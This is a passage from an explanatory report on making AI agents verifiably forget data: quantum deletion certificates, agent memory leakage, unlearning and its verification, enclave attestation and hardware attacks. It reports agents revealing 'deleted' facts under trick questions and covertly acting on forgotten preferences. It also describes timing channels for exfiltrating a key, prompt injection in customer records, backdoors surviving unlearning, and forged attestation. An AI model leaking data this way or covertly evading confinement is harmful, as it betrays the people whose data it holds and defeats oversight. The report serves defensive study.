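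To delete the message instead, the agent measures all four photons in the diagonal basis and reports the results, say 0, 0, 1, 1, as the deletion certificate. The wholesaler ignores the first and third results and checks that the second is 0 and the fourth is 1. The measurement also replaces the upright bits of photons 1 and 3 with random ones, so even if the key leaks the next day, the agent will learn only which photons once carried the bits it needs.

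An agent that wanted to keep the message could measure every photon in the upright basis and save the results until the key leaked. It would then have to guess both check bits and would pass one time in four. With 100 check photons, it would pass about once in 10^30 attempts. Measuring only photon 1 this way would be less risky, but the agent also needs photon 3, because neither bit alone reveals anything about their combination. The full scheme uses many more photons, mixes the hidden bits more thoroughly and tolerates some equipment errors.

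The certificate proves deletion only if the agent doesn't have the key when it produces the certificate. An agent with the key knows the bases, so it can measure photons 1 and 3 upright to read the message, measure photons 2 and 4 diagonally to get the correct check bits, and make up the other two results. Its certificate will pass every time, and the agent will still have the message as ordinary information, which it can copy like any other file.

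Like destroying a key, certified deletion therefore works for a backup the agent stores without opening, but not for records it has to read.

### Leasing a key

Secure key leasing applies the same physics to the decryption key. The owner gives the agent a key stored as a quantum state that can decrypt any number of messages. The agent can reuse the key because a measurement hardly disturbs the state when its result is practically certain. At the end of the lease, the agent returns the key or destroys it with a measurement that produces a certificate. After that, the agent can't decrypt newly encrypted messages from the owner, even if it behaved dishonestly throughout.

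The agent still has everything it decrypted during the lease, and the owner should assume it has read every encrypted file it could reach. But if the agent received only the 500 records it needed for its job from an archive of a million, it could not open the remaining records if it came across them later. With an ordinary key, the owner would have to re-encrypt the remaining records to get the same protection.

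A related idea applies to signing keys, which a thief could use to create new credentials. *One-shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication* (2020) describes a secret key that can sign only one message and then destroys itself. An owner who had given an agent such a key could ask the agent to sign the words "not used". A valid signature would show that the agent had not signed anything else and no longer could. An ordinary key cannot provide this proof, because its holder can copy it before signing. The 2020 construction relies on an idealised program that people can run but not inspect, and the paper gives only a heuristic way to build one.

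The honest parties in Broadbent and Islam's scheme need only prepare and measure single qubits, which commercial equipment for quantum key distribution already does. Storing qubits is harder. An agent could avoid storage by measuring the photons on arrival, but it would then have to choose immediately between keeping the message and deleting it. To delete an encrypted backup after a week, the agent would have to preserve the photons' quantum states for that week. A leased key would have to last as long as the job and survive repeated use. In 2025, physicists at Caltech reported an array of 6,100 atomic qubits whose quantum states lasted about 13 seconds.

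## What stays in an agent's context, stored memory and weights

The wholesaler usually wants the agent to lose one record and keep the rest so that it can go on working, but wiping a machine removes everything on it. The record may have reached the agent's running context, its stored memory or its weights, and even an operator who honestly tries to remove it from all three can fail.

### A home address revoked in the middle of a task

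Suppose the agent is arranging a day's deliveries. At step 8, it looks up the address of a florist who works from home on Elm Street. It then writes a progress summary, which says to deliver her parcel last because Elm Street is near the depot. It also plans to book a van for Elm Street and drafts a message to the driver. After step 20, the florist withdraws permission to use her address, and the operator deletes it from the agent's memory. The summary, plan and draft still mention Elm Street, and all three will be in the model's input at its next step.

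The address also leaves a trace that nobody can read as text. As a model reads, it computes numbers for each word and stores them in a cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole context at every step. Because the numbers for each word depend on the words before it, the address may have influenced every cache entry since step 8.

Yao and colleagues measured how often an agent reveals a fact after its stored record is deleted. In 280 test episodes, a small open model read a fact, used it in later work and then received a request to forget it. When the next task called for the fact, such as booking an appointment near the user's home, the agent revealed it in 86% to 100% of episodes, depending on the test set. Deleting the stored record did not change these rates at all.

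Telling the model to forget the fact reduced leaks to between 0% and 72% when the researchers made one ordinary request. But when they put six different questions to the same agent, it revealed the fact in answer to at least one of them every time. Just asking the agent what it had been told to forget worked in at least 87% of cases.

An agent can also act on a fact without mentioning it. In another test, the user had ruled out one of two similar providers and then withdrawn that preference. An otherwise identical agent that was never given the preference avoided this provider 32% of the time. After an ordinary deletion or an instruction to forget, the agent avoided it every time. Removing the original text but leaving the agent's own notes reduced this only to 80%. The agent never mentioned the preference in these runs, so an operator who searched its replies for it would have concluded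 that every method had worked.

### Replaying the task without the address

Yao and colleagues' remedy is to reconstruct what the twin would have done. They treat the agent as a system that moves from one state to the next:

state after step t = F(state after step t − 1, what arrives at step t).

F stands for the model and its surrounding software, and the state includes the context, the cache, the working notes and any plans the agent has not yet carried out. The twin receives the same inputs with the address removed. The agent and its twin are identical up to step 7, because the address has not yet arrived, but anything may differ from step 8 onwards.

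The operator therefore restores the state after step 7 and reruns steps 8 to 20 with the address removed, which takes 13 steps instead of 20. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no exact method that works from stored states and reruns can take fewer steps. A seemingly faster shortcut, deleting only the fact's own entries from the cache, still leaked the fact in up to 93% of episodes. It also made the agent behave less like the twin than doing nothing did.

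Replaying worked in every test. The agent revealed nothing in response to any of the six questions, and it avoided the provider 32% of the time, the same rate as the twin. On average the model recomputed 133 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,235 for restarting the whole session. When the researchers fixed the random choices, the replayed agent's output matched that of a fresh restart word for word in all 450 comparisons.

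The method works only if the operator recorded every input and knows when the address first arrived. That record also contains the address, so the operator has to edit the record afterwards. Replay cannot take back a message that has already reached the driver. It also treats people's later messages as fixed, although the florist might have written something different if the agent had not mentioned her street.

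### Notes that outlive the original

Much of an agent's stored memory consists of summaries and facts that the model wrote itself. The record of what information each one came from is called its lineage. If the lineage is missing or incomplete, an operator who deletes the original information won't know which summaries and facts to delete with it.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen an invented code with otherwise identical agents that had not. The first group's memory software copied the code into a summary. The researchers then deleted the original record and asked each agent one direct question about the code. The open model Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact code for 68% of 200 invented users, and for 64% of another 200 with less familiar kinds of code. The agents that had never seen the codes gave none. With up to ten questions, the most successful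 questioning strategies recovered 73.5% and 74.5% of the codes.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. The summary joined the old records together word for word, so the model only had to repeat a code that was still in its context. In a second, harder experiment, the complete code no longer appeared anywhere, but its three parts remained in separate records and the model knew the rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was also missing, none of them rebuilt the code, but they still revealed each of the other two parts in at least 66% of cases.

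Recovery of the deleted information fell to zero when the researchers removed every summary that listed the deleted record as a source and rebuilt each one from its remaining sources. But their software had recorded every source perfectly, and they call the result an idealised upper bound on what such a clean-up can achieve.

A test can also report a clean deletion by mistake. In the same study, two of the models scored zero with one answer format because the scoring program looked for the code in the wrong part of the reply, although in one set of 104 users the code was in 77 of the first model's replies and 78 of the second's. An operator who relies on an automatic check should first confirm that it detects a secret nobody has deleted.

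### Asking an agent to forget

Most users can't edit an agent's memory directly and have to ask the agent to do it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, placed 135 such requests in 50 long invented conversations. They tested six memory systems with up to three language models, and also tried keeping the whole conversation in a model's context. Each conversation had a control version without the requests, so that a system got no credit for forgetting a fact it had never stored.

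A system passed a request only if it stopped revealing the information, resisted five kinds of trick question, kept unrelated facts and could still learn similar new ones. The best combination passed two of the 135 requests, and most passed none. The standard is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole request, but systems also did poorly on plain questions about the facts they were meant to forget, where the best score was 54%.

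Often a request to forget or replace a fact did not change what was already stored. The simplest system stored "please forget my address" as another message. Another compressed the conversation into notes and never edited them. When a user replaced an old fact with a new one, the systems running on the two stronger models usually gave the new value, but they kept the old one in memory and revealed it when asked trick questions.

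Other failures went the opposite way, with agents failing to provide facts that nobody had asked them to forget. With one model, the memory system LangMem answered only 20% of the questions about such facts. It had stored only about half of the facts in the control conversations, which probably explains part of this. A model that kept the whole conversation in context often replied that it didn't have the information, even when it did. Such an agent would stop giving out the florist's address, as she wanted, but would also stop giving the wholesaler anyone else's.

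Commercial assistants have a "delete" button, which should be more reliable than a request in conversation. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five assistants in June and July 2026. The researchers created two fictional people with 83 personal attributes, such as health conditions and family events, and chose unusual values to make guessing harder. They told the assistants about these people in ordinary conversations, deleted all the memory and chat history, and asked about them again.

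| Assistant | Average share of answers that disclosed the attribute after complete deletion |
|---|---|
| Claude | 2.1% |
| Gemini | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 10.4% |
| Replika | 15.4% |
| ChatGPT | 17.8% |

The order is only a rough guide. When asked directly, Copilot disclosed 23.8% of attributes with one method of setting up the accounts and 1.9% with another. Some attributes, such as relationship status, are also easier to guess than others. But ChatGPT continued to mention details as specific as an invented user's ulcerative colitis, which it is unlikely to have guessed.

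The screen that lists what an assistant remembers was also unreliable. Before deletion, assistants revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the attributes when asked directly than the screen showed, and the Gemini and Copilot screens at first showed none. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has stored nothing.

### Deleted entries that someone can rebuild

Many memory systems store each note both as text and as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the note's meaning. Embeddings let the agent search for notes on a similar subject. To keep searches fast, the database links similar embeddings into a network. Removing one would disturb the network, so many databases mark it as deleted and leave it on the disk.

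In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia extracts in each of three vector stores and deleted 500. ChromaDB returned nothing in searches for deleted entries, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from its files. The FAISS index they used has no delete function. Weaviate's files grew after the deletion, which suggests that it also kept the embeddings, although the researchers could not extract them.

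They then used an existing program that turns embeddings back into approximate text. From 98 deleted biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these could have been lucky guesses, so they also tried 50 deleted entries whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. The program recovered at least one name or place from nine of them. It did very badly on real intensive-care notes, which are full of doctors' shorthand. A surviving embedding therefore can't always be read today, but a better program may make it readable later.

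Deleting the florist's address from such a database hides it only from an agent limited to search queries. An agent that can open the database's files still has access to the entry, as do the operator and anyone who steals a backup.

### Destroying keys along the lineage

A database can avoid leaving readable embeddings behind by encrypting each one with its own key and destroying that key on request. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered no personal details after doing this, but they warn that the ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common database program, can leave the key on the disk. Destroying an entry's key also leaves any summaries the model wrote from that entry readable, because they have their own keys.

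Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, solve this by making the key of each note depend on the keys of everything it came from:

key of summary = H(key of source 1, key of source 2, …, the summary's own secret number).

H requires all of its inputs, so if the florist's message is source 1 and its key disappears, nobody can compute the summary's key. The same is true of any profile the agent later wrote from the summary and of copies in old backups, and the operator doesn't have to find any of them.

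The system also needs a way to destroy one source's key without keeping a separate list of all the others, so it generates the keys from a tree. A secret number at the top produces two more, each of those produces another two, and so on down to the keys at the bottom. Suppose there are eight keys, numbered 000 to 111 by the left and right turns that lead to them. To destroy key 011, the system deletes the top number and keeps only the numbers at branches 1, 00 and 010. These three still produce the other seven keys, but nobody can use them to work out 011.

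To test the system, the researchers hid 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a model write the memories. They then asked the system to forget the secrets and gave an attacker every file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker learned at least what 70 of the secrets were about. With a separate key for each entry, the figure was 67, and in 60 of those cases the attacker could read the exact secret in a note the model had written. With keys that followed the lineage, the figure was zero.

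This result depends on a cautious rule for recording lineage, which counts everything in the model's context as a source of whatever it wrote. When Ameur and colleagues counted only the three most similar items, the attacker learned the subject of 13 of the 71 secrets, because the model had sometimes drawn on an item that the similarity measure left out.

The cautious rule destroys many harmless memories. If a random 1% of messages is forgotten, a note written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving (0.99^4). A note that draws on 100 messages, directly or through older summaries, has a 37% chance (0.99^100). In the tests, forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time. When the model rewrote the lost notes from the surviving messages, its answers returned to their earlier quality.

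The scheme assumes that nobody copied the secret number at the top of the tree before the request. An operator who did could still decrypt everything afterwards, so the wholesaler gets protection against a later thief but no proof that the operator didn't keep a copy. Running the memory in an enclave might help with that. The scheme also fails if the florist gave her address in a second message that nobody asked the agent to forget, or if the agent had already sent the address somewhere else. It cannot remove anything the model learned in training.

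### When task information reaches the weights

The florist's address can enter the weights only if someone trains a model on a record of the task. Companies may do this because transcripts of real work help them improve their models. Some agents also learn continuously from one user. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how one private fact, such as a medical restriction, can pass from such an agent's memory into its standing instructions, its reusable skills and its weights. An operator can keep the address out of the weights by keeping the wholesaler's logs out of training.

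Once a record is in the weights, nobody can simply delete it, because training spreads its influence over many of them. The most reliable remedy is exact unlearning, in which the operator discards the model and trains a new one without the record. For a large language model this is very expensive. The operator can cut the cost by dividing the training data into, say, ten parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Then only the model trained on the florist's record has to be retrained.

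For some simple models, exact unlearning takes little computation. If a model predicts a customer's next order as the average of past orders of 10, 20 and 60, it needs to store only their sum, 90, and their count, 3. To remove the 60, the operator subtracts it and gets an average of 30 ÷ 2 = 15, the same as if the model had never used the 60. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to a whole image classifier. For each of 2,400 deletion requests, subtraction gave the same model as retraining, apart from tiny rounding errors.

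Guaranteeing exact deletion from every weight reduced accuracy. The version that did this classified only 49% of images correctly on a standard test with ten categories. A version built on an ordinary pretrained network reached 98%, but this method could not remove anything from the pretrained part.

### Knowledge that comes back

Because retraining costs so much, most work on large models uses approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to make the model behave as if it had been retrained. A common method runs training in reverse, making the unwanted answer less likely with each step.

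Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found a simple way to recover unlearned information. They trained a model on invented birth years, blood types, insurance numbers and postcodes for 400 fictional people, then applied five unlearning methods to some of this data. After one method, the model usually replied with nonsense when asked for a postcode. But the method had made the correct letters and digits the model's least likely outputs. By choosing the least likely letter or digit each time, the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes.

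The unlearned model ranked the correct characters last so consistently that an attacker could work out the postcodes from its rankings. An otherwise identical model that had never seen the postcodes would not show this pattern. The attack requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which the operator would have but a user of an ordinary chat service would not.

Further training can also bring the information back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that after three common unlearning methods, a model rapidly recovered the knowledge when trained on the forgotten material again. Any model would learn something from that material, so the relevant measure is the speed of recovery. Recovery was slower with the paper's own method, but not as slow as in a model retrained without the data.

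*Representational Inertia* (2026) tried to distinguish knowledge a model had kept after unlearning from knowledge the test itself put back. Copying internal signals from the original model into the unlearned model restored the forgotten knowledge, but the original could have supplied it. A signal computed from the unlearned model alone also restored part of the knowledge, so at least some of it had survived unlearning.

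The clearest demonstration involved a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes an image classifier give an answer the attacker chose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumed that the operator had identified only 10% of the images that taught the model this pattern. Adjusting a single layer reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but earlier layers still detected the pattern, and the backdoor came back after one to ten steps of further training.

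Retraining did even worse in this experiment, leaving the success rate at 76% to 100%. The operator had removed only the images it knew about, and the new model learned the same thing from the other 90%. Exact unlearning, like deleting notes, therefore depends on a complete lineage. If the florist's address appears in forty transcripts and the operator finds only four, the address can remain in the model even after perfect retraining.

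### Why neither outputs nor weights can prove unlearning

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that no test of a model's outputs can show that it has lost the information. Any model that passes such a test can be modified by adding to one of its inner layers everything the original model computed there, and connecting these additions to the output with weights of zero. The modified model gives the same answer to every input, so it passes too, but anyone who looks inside can recover whatever information the original held. Questioning an agent has the same limit, as argued earlier, but here the limit doesn't depend on deception.

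One proposed test of unlearning compares each layer of the model with those of several models trained without the data. Retrained models are the right standard because even they may work out some of the missing information from similar examples. But training several of them takes more computation than the retraining that approximate unlearning was meant to avoid.

Examining the weights cannot settle the question either. Thudi and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can swap records in the training log without changing the resulting model. Suppose one training step uses two records. The florist's record would raise a certain weight by 4 and the other would raise it by 2, so the step raises it by their average, 3. Two other customers' records that would raise it by 1 and 5 have the same average, so the trainer can list those in the log instead.

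A real step changes many weights at once, so a substitute rarely matches exactly. But different chips round numbers differently, so a verifier who reruns the step has to accept small differences, and the trainer only needs a substitute that falls within this tolerance.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) makes the problem look less hopeless. It shows that suitable substitutes are extremely rare. If ε is the tolerance, d is the number of values in a record and r is roughly the number of ways to vary the record without much effect on the training step, then substitutes take up at most a fraction

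ε^((d − r)/2)

of the possible records. With a tolerance of 0.01 and d − r = 40, that is 0.01^20, or one in 10^40. An honest log is therefore very unlikely to match a model by accident. The result makes an exception for data that someone has engineered for the purpose, however, and a dishonest trainer would do exactly that.

A verifier can respond by checking the training run more strictly. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an operator prove, without revealing the data, that it carried out a computation correctly. The method also includes defences against two known ways of finding substitute records. The proof is much better evidence than the operator's word, but it covers only one training run, so the operator could carry out that run honestly and still use a copy of the old model.

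*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods and found none that gave users evidence of deletion while also forgetting well, preserving the model's other abilities and hiding whose data it had used. The paper proposes extra training that makes the model respond to the forgotten data in a recognisable way, and then hides this signal from everyone except auditors. But an otherwise identical model that never saw the data would not show this signal, and it is hard to see what would stop a dishonest operator from adding the signal without removing the data.

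*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) concludes that no method of verifying unlearning is yet both accurate and widely usable. Most tests that outsiders can run rely on a model's predictions, which the company under audit supplies, so the company could use one model to answer the auditor and another to serve its customers.

### Retraining the model or deleting it

The UK Information Commissioner's Office acknowledged in draft guidance, quoted by Jarin and colleagues, that erasing personal data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. The choice between retraining and deletion depends on how much the operator is willing to lose and whether anyone still has the old model.

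| What the operator does | What it costs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the weights | Little computing, and perhaps some of the model's other abilities | Knowledge that further training or a closer look can bring back |
| Retrains without the record | As much as the original training, or less if the data was in separate parts | Other copies of the record in the training data, and the old model |
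| Deletes the model | Everything useful the model had learned | Copies, earlier versions and other models trained from it |

Retraining a model to remove data can make the old version more dangerous. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (2025) describes an attacker who has both versions of a language model and uses the differences between them to reconstruct the removed text. In some tests, this doubled the attacker's success rate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same weakness in their exact method. An attacker with both models could pick the deleted record out of a pair 89% to 98% of the time, while an attacker with only the new model did no better than chance.

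An operator that retrains a model therefore also has to erase the old weights, which it can't do if it has published them. If it deletes the model without replacing it, an attacker has no new model to compare with the old one. But the operator still has to find every copy, and in July OpenAI overlooked one for six days.

A large model's size helps the verifier a little, because a hidden copy of it is much easier to detect than a hidden password. This advantage disappears if the operator trained the wholesaler's records into an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a general model. The operator can delete the adapter without losing the rest of the model, but the adapter file may be small enough to email.

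## Hardware attestation that an agent kept nothing

With an enclave, the wholesaler can check that the agent is running somewhere the customer list cannot leave before sending the list. Wiping a machine or retraining a model happens after the operator has already had the wholesaler's records and the chance to copy them.

### Five steps before the secret arrives

On recent servers, an enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which the processor isolates even from the server's owner. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which the processor generates a random key for each virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with it. The host software, which runs the physical server, can pause or shut down the virtual machine but does not have the key.

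The wholesaler cannot see any of this, so a dishonest operator could run the agent on an ordinary server and claim it is an enclave. Remote attestation is meant to rule this out.

1. The wholesaler reads the published code of the program that will run the agent, builds the program itself and computes the digest that the chip should report. Every build has to come out identical, because one timestamp in a file would change the digest.
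2. The operator starts the program in an enclave. As each page (a small block of memory) loads, a security processor on the chip adds it to a running digest.
3. The wholesaler sends a new random number. The program creates a pair of encryption keys for this conversation and asks the security processor for a report. The report contains the final digest, called the measurement, and a digest of the random number and the program's public key. The security processor signs it with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip.
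4. The wholesaler checks that AMD's certificates vouch for the signing key, that the measurement matches its own, and that debugging mode is off. It also checks the random number, since an old report would not include it.
5. The wholesaler encrypts the customer list so that only the program in the enclave can read it, and sends it.

The running digest in the second step follows the rule

new digest = H(old digest, the page's contents, its address, its settings).

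Each digest depends on the one before, so even loading the same pages in a different order gives a different measurement.

When the job ends, the program deletes the list and shuts down. Any data left in the memory chips is encrypted, and nobody can read it once the processor has discarded the key.

### Confinement has to come first

Attestation works by ruling out unseen storage. The agent can still copy the list inside the enclave and lie about having done so. But if it can't write anywhere else, every copy disappears when the enclave shuts down.

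The enclave stops outsiders from looking in, but the program inside can still send data out. The program that the wholesaler checked in the first step must therefore confine the agent by giving it no internet access and nowhere permanent to write. A program that saves an encrypted copy of the list on the operator's disk and keeps the key for its next run will still pass attestation, and the wholesaler will discover the problem only by reading the code.

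Confinement also has to begin before the agent learns the secret. If the agent read the list on an ordinary server on Monday, the operator can move it into an enclave on Tuesday and produce a valid attestation report, even though Monday's copy is still on the server. For the same reason, the enclave that ran an X account had to replace the passwords that the account's original owners knew. The wholesaler's agent has already finished its job, so attestation can help only with the next job.

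The language model has to run inside the enclave too, or customers' names would leave with every request. This is now practical. Schlegel and Sun cite tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which the protection slowed the work by no more than 7%. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that keeps an agent's stored memory in enclaves, with less than 20% overhead. The prototype can use a small model of its own or pass requests to Google's Gemini. Whatever it sends to Gemini leaves the enclave, and the user then depends on Google to delete it.

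An operator can also pause the enclave just before the program deletes the list, because the hardware does not guarantee that a program will ever finish. The list then still exists, but nobody can read it without breaking the enclave, so the wholesaler has lock-out rather than erasure. The wholesaler can at least detect this by having the program send a signed message after the deletion, and treating the list as undeleted until the message arrives.

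### A game in which a player can forget

Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun ask what changes if a player can take a pill that erases chosen memories. For a software agent, an enclave that deletes its contents could have the same effect.

Information sets represent what a player knows. Each one is a group of situations that the player can't tell apart when it is his turn to choose. Someone who has seen a card has separate information sets for a king and a queen, and forgetting the card merges them. Taking X does not change anyone's payoffs, and the other players can see when a player takes it. Five conditions define its effect.

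1. A player who does not take X knows exactly what he would have known in the ordinary game. He also always knows whether he has taken it.
2. X can only remove knowledge. If he can tell two situations apart after taking it, he could have done so without it.
3. The order of events stays consistent. If one decision comes before another, and that one before a third, the first also comes before the third.
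4. Forgotten things do not come back. If two situations look the same to him and the same things happen next, they go on looking the same, provided that he has the same choices in both.
5. The effect does not depend on when he takes X, so he can commit himself in advance to forgetting something he has not yet seen.

The fourth condition is close to erasure, since it requires that no copy survive for the player to find later. The first condition prevents X from reaching counterfactual equivalence, because a player who has forgotten something knows that he forgot it, while his twin never had anything to forget.

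Schlegel and Sun apply the game to Arrow's paradox through the story of a spy who wants to sell a list of names to the KGB. The KGB pays a middleman before it reads the list, and holds the spy while it checks the names. If the KGB doesn't want the list, it takes X and gets its money back. If it wants the list, the spy gets the money, and the KGB can require the spy to take X so that nobody else can buy the same names.

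Their example has no payoffs, but made-up figures can show how the scheme works. Suppose a seller offers a formula that is worth $100,000 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it works. The seller knows whether it works and, if it does, could make $55,000 from it without the buyer.

A buyer who can't inspect the formula will pay at most $50,000, the average value, so a seller with a working formula will refuse. Now suppose the buyer puts $60,000 in escrow and has an agent inspect the formula in an enclave.

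| The formula | The buyer pays and keeps it | He takes the refund and forgets it | He takes the refund and secretly keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Gains $40,000 | Gains nothing | Gains $100,000 |
| Doesn't work | Loses $60,000 | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

If the buyer really will forget, he pays when the formula works and takes the refund when it doesn't. He expects to gain half of $40,000, or $20,000, and the seller of a working formula gets $60,000 instead of $55,000. If the buyer can secretly keep a copy, he always takes the refund, and the seller should never agree to an inspection.

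The forgetting does not have to be perfect. If an attempt to keep a copy succeeds with probability q and the buyer faces no penalty for trying, taking the refund is worth an expected $100,000 × q to him when the formula works. He prefers to pay as long as q is below 0.4.

Even after he forgets the formula, the buyer remembers taking the refund, so he can work out that the formula was worthless. That could hurt a seller who hopes to offer it to someone else.

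### NDAI agreements

Stephenson and colleagues developed a similar scheme for an inventor and an investor, each with an AI agent. The agents meet in an enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either exits, the enclave deletes the session.

Their main result compares this with bargaining in the open. Suppose an invention is worth ω with the investor's help, and the inventor could get a fraction α of that alone. In the open, the inventor discloses nothing, because of Arrow's paradox, and gets αω. In the enclave, the only equilibrium is for the inventor to disclose everything, at a price of

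(1 + α)/2 × ω.

If the invention is worth $1 million with investment and $400,000 without it, the price is $700,000. The inventor and the investor are each $300,000 better off than without a deal.

The proof assumes that the agents want exactly what their owners want and can judge the invention correctly. It also assumes that the invention is worth no more than a security limit, Φ. The two sides can raise this limit by splitting the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that several providers would have to collude to steal it. Φ rises with the number that would have to collude, the chance that a theft is noticed, and the size of the penalty. An inventor with something more valuable than Φ should reveal only part of it. If Φ were $600,000 in the example, the inventor would sell a part worth $600,000 for $420,000 and could still make $160,000 from the rest.

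Stephenson and colleagues also let the agents make mistakes about payment. The investor can limit the damage by giving its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low. In one example, the investor stopped expecting a profit when the size of error reached 0.4, and a budget cap raised that threshold to 0.6.

The inventor could use cryptography to prove selected facts about the invention without disclosing all of it. Stephenson and colleagues object that the investor may not know which facts to ask about. For example, someone who wants a forklift might mistakenly buy an elephant because they saw proof only that it can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel.

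A later experiment casts doubt on the assumption about agents. *Security awareness in LLM agents* had ten language models act as an inventor's agent and scored how much they disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. None of the models was actually running in an enclave.

| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It was in an enclave, according to its instructions | 0.45 |
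| The same, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| The same, but the check failed | 0.09 |

A failed check made every model more cautious. But an unsupported claim in the instructions raised average disclosure far more than a successful check did, and three models disclosed less after the check passed, with GPT-4o's disclosure falling by about 71%. The inventor can avoid relying on the model's judgement by having ordinary software check the report and withhold the invention until the check passes. The agent might still disclose less than it should afterwards, and the main result depends on full disclosure.

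### What Apple attests and what it promises

In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple promised that the servers would use people's data only to answer their requests, would not keep it afterwards, even in logs, and would not let Apple's staff see it. Apple seals off the whole server instead of one enclave on it.

Apple also promised to publish every version of the software it deploys, and to list each version's measurement in a public log that allows additions but not changes. A phone sends its request only to servers that attest to running a version in the log. Since researchers can examine every version in the log, Apple can't secretly give one customer a version that keeps data.

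The attestation proves only which software a server is running. Researchers have to study that software to establish that it keeps nothing, and they could miss a fault. Users also have to trust Apple's hardware. Apple designs the servers' chips and certifies the keys that sign the reports, so a phone could not detect a rigged chip that Apple had certified as genuine. The wholesaler would depend on AMD in the same way, but at least AMD would not be running the agent.

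### What can leave through the front door

An agent has to produce some output, which can contain the secret. If the wholesaler's agent writes a 500-word summary of the customer list, the summary can include dozens of names. The program around the agent can prevent this by releasing only answers in a fixed form, such as "deal" or "no deal".

Even then, the agent can send information by choosing when to answer. Asad and colleagues note that the host software can see how long operations take. If a negotiation may end at any second within an hour, the agent can choose among 3,600 times, enough to send almost 12 bits. Eleven such sessions could carry a 128-bit key. The program could hold every answer until the hour was up, but the enclave's activity might still show the host when the agent had stopped working.

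Many jobs need more output than one word. The wholesaler's agent has to write records to the new database, which is harmless because the wholesaler owns the database. It also has to send customers' names to the data-cleaning service, and an enclave on the agent's side cannot make that service delete them. The wholesaler could either require the service to run in an enclave too or do without the service.

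The code may also have faults. Asad and colleagues point out that a measurement identifies a program but does not show that it behaves well, so a program with a hidden back door still gets a valid report. The report describes only how the program started, so it does not change if someone takes control of the program later.

The measurement covers only what the enclave loads at launch, so a program that reads the agent's weights from disk afterwards has to check their digest itself. A matching digest shows that the operator has not swapped the model, but nobody can tell what the model will do by inspecting its billions of weights. For example, hidden instructions in a customer record might cause it to include other customers' names in its answer. The wholesaler should therefore rely on the limits in the surrounding program, which people can read, and assume that the agent will try to get the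 list out.

### Attacks on the hardware

Anyone who can open the server may be able to defeat the enclave. Researchers published three such attacks in 2025, all using an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory.

In Battering RAM, the interposer redirects the processor's requests to give an attacker access to protected memory. KU Leuven reports that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham built the device for less than €50 and that it worked on both Intel and AMD servers. WireTap, an attack on Intel's older SGX enclaves, needed about $1,000 of equipment, according to The Hacker News (2025). In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the approach to newer servers with DDR5 memory for under $1,000. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

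WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in how the processor encrypts memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker who watches the memory traffic can gradually build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their contents.

TEE.fail extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for any program without running an enclave. If the operator did this, the wholesaler would see a valid signature and the right measurement in the fourth step, then send the customer list to an ordinary computer in the fifth.

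Intel and AMD both replied that their enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's earlier position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) ruled out a fix. Intel advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places. That is reasonable for a company worried about hackers, but the wholesaler wants protection from the agent's operator, who may own the server and keep it on site.

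The attacks also weaken the case for NDAI agreements. Stephenson and colleagues argue that breaking into an enclave may leave evidence, but KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace. If a theft cannot be detected, Φ in Stephenson and colleagues' formula falls to zero, and their main result does not cover even a cheap invention.

A repair still looked unlikely in 2026. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes waiting for better hardware as unrealistic. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer that drops the processor's writes to memory, so the enclave keeps using old data. The researchers used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX enclaves.

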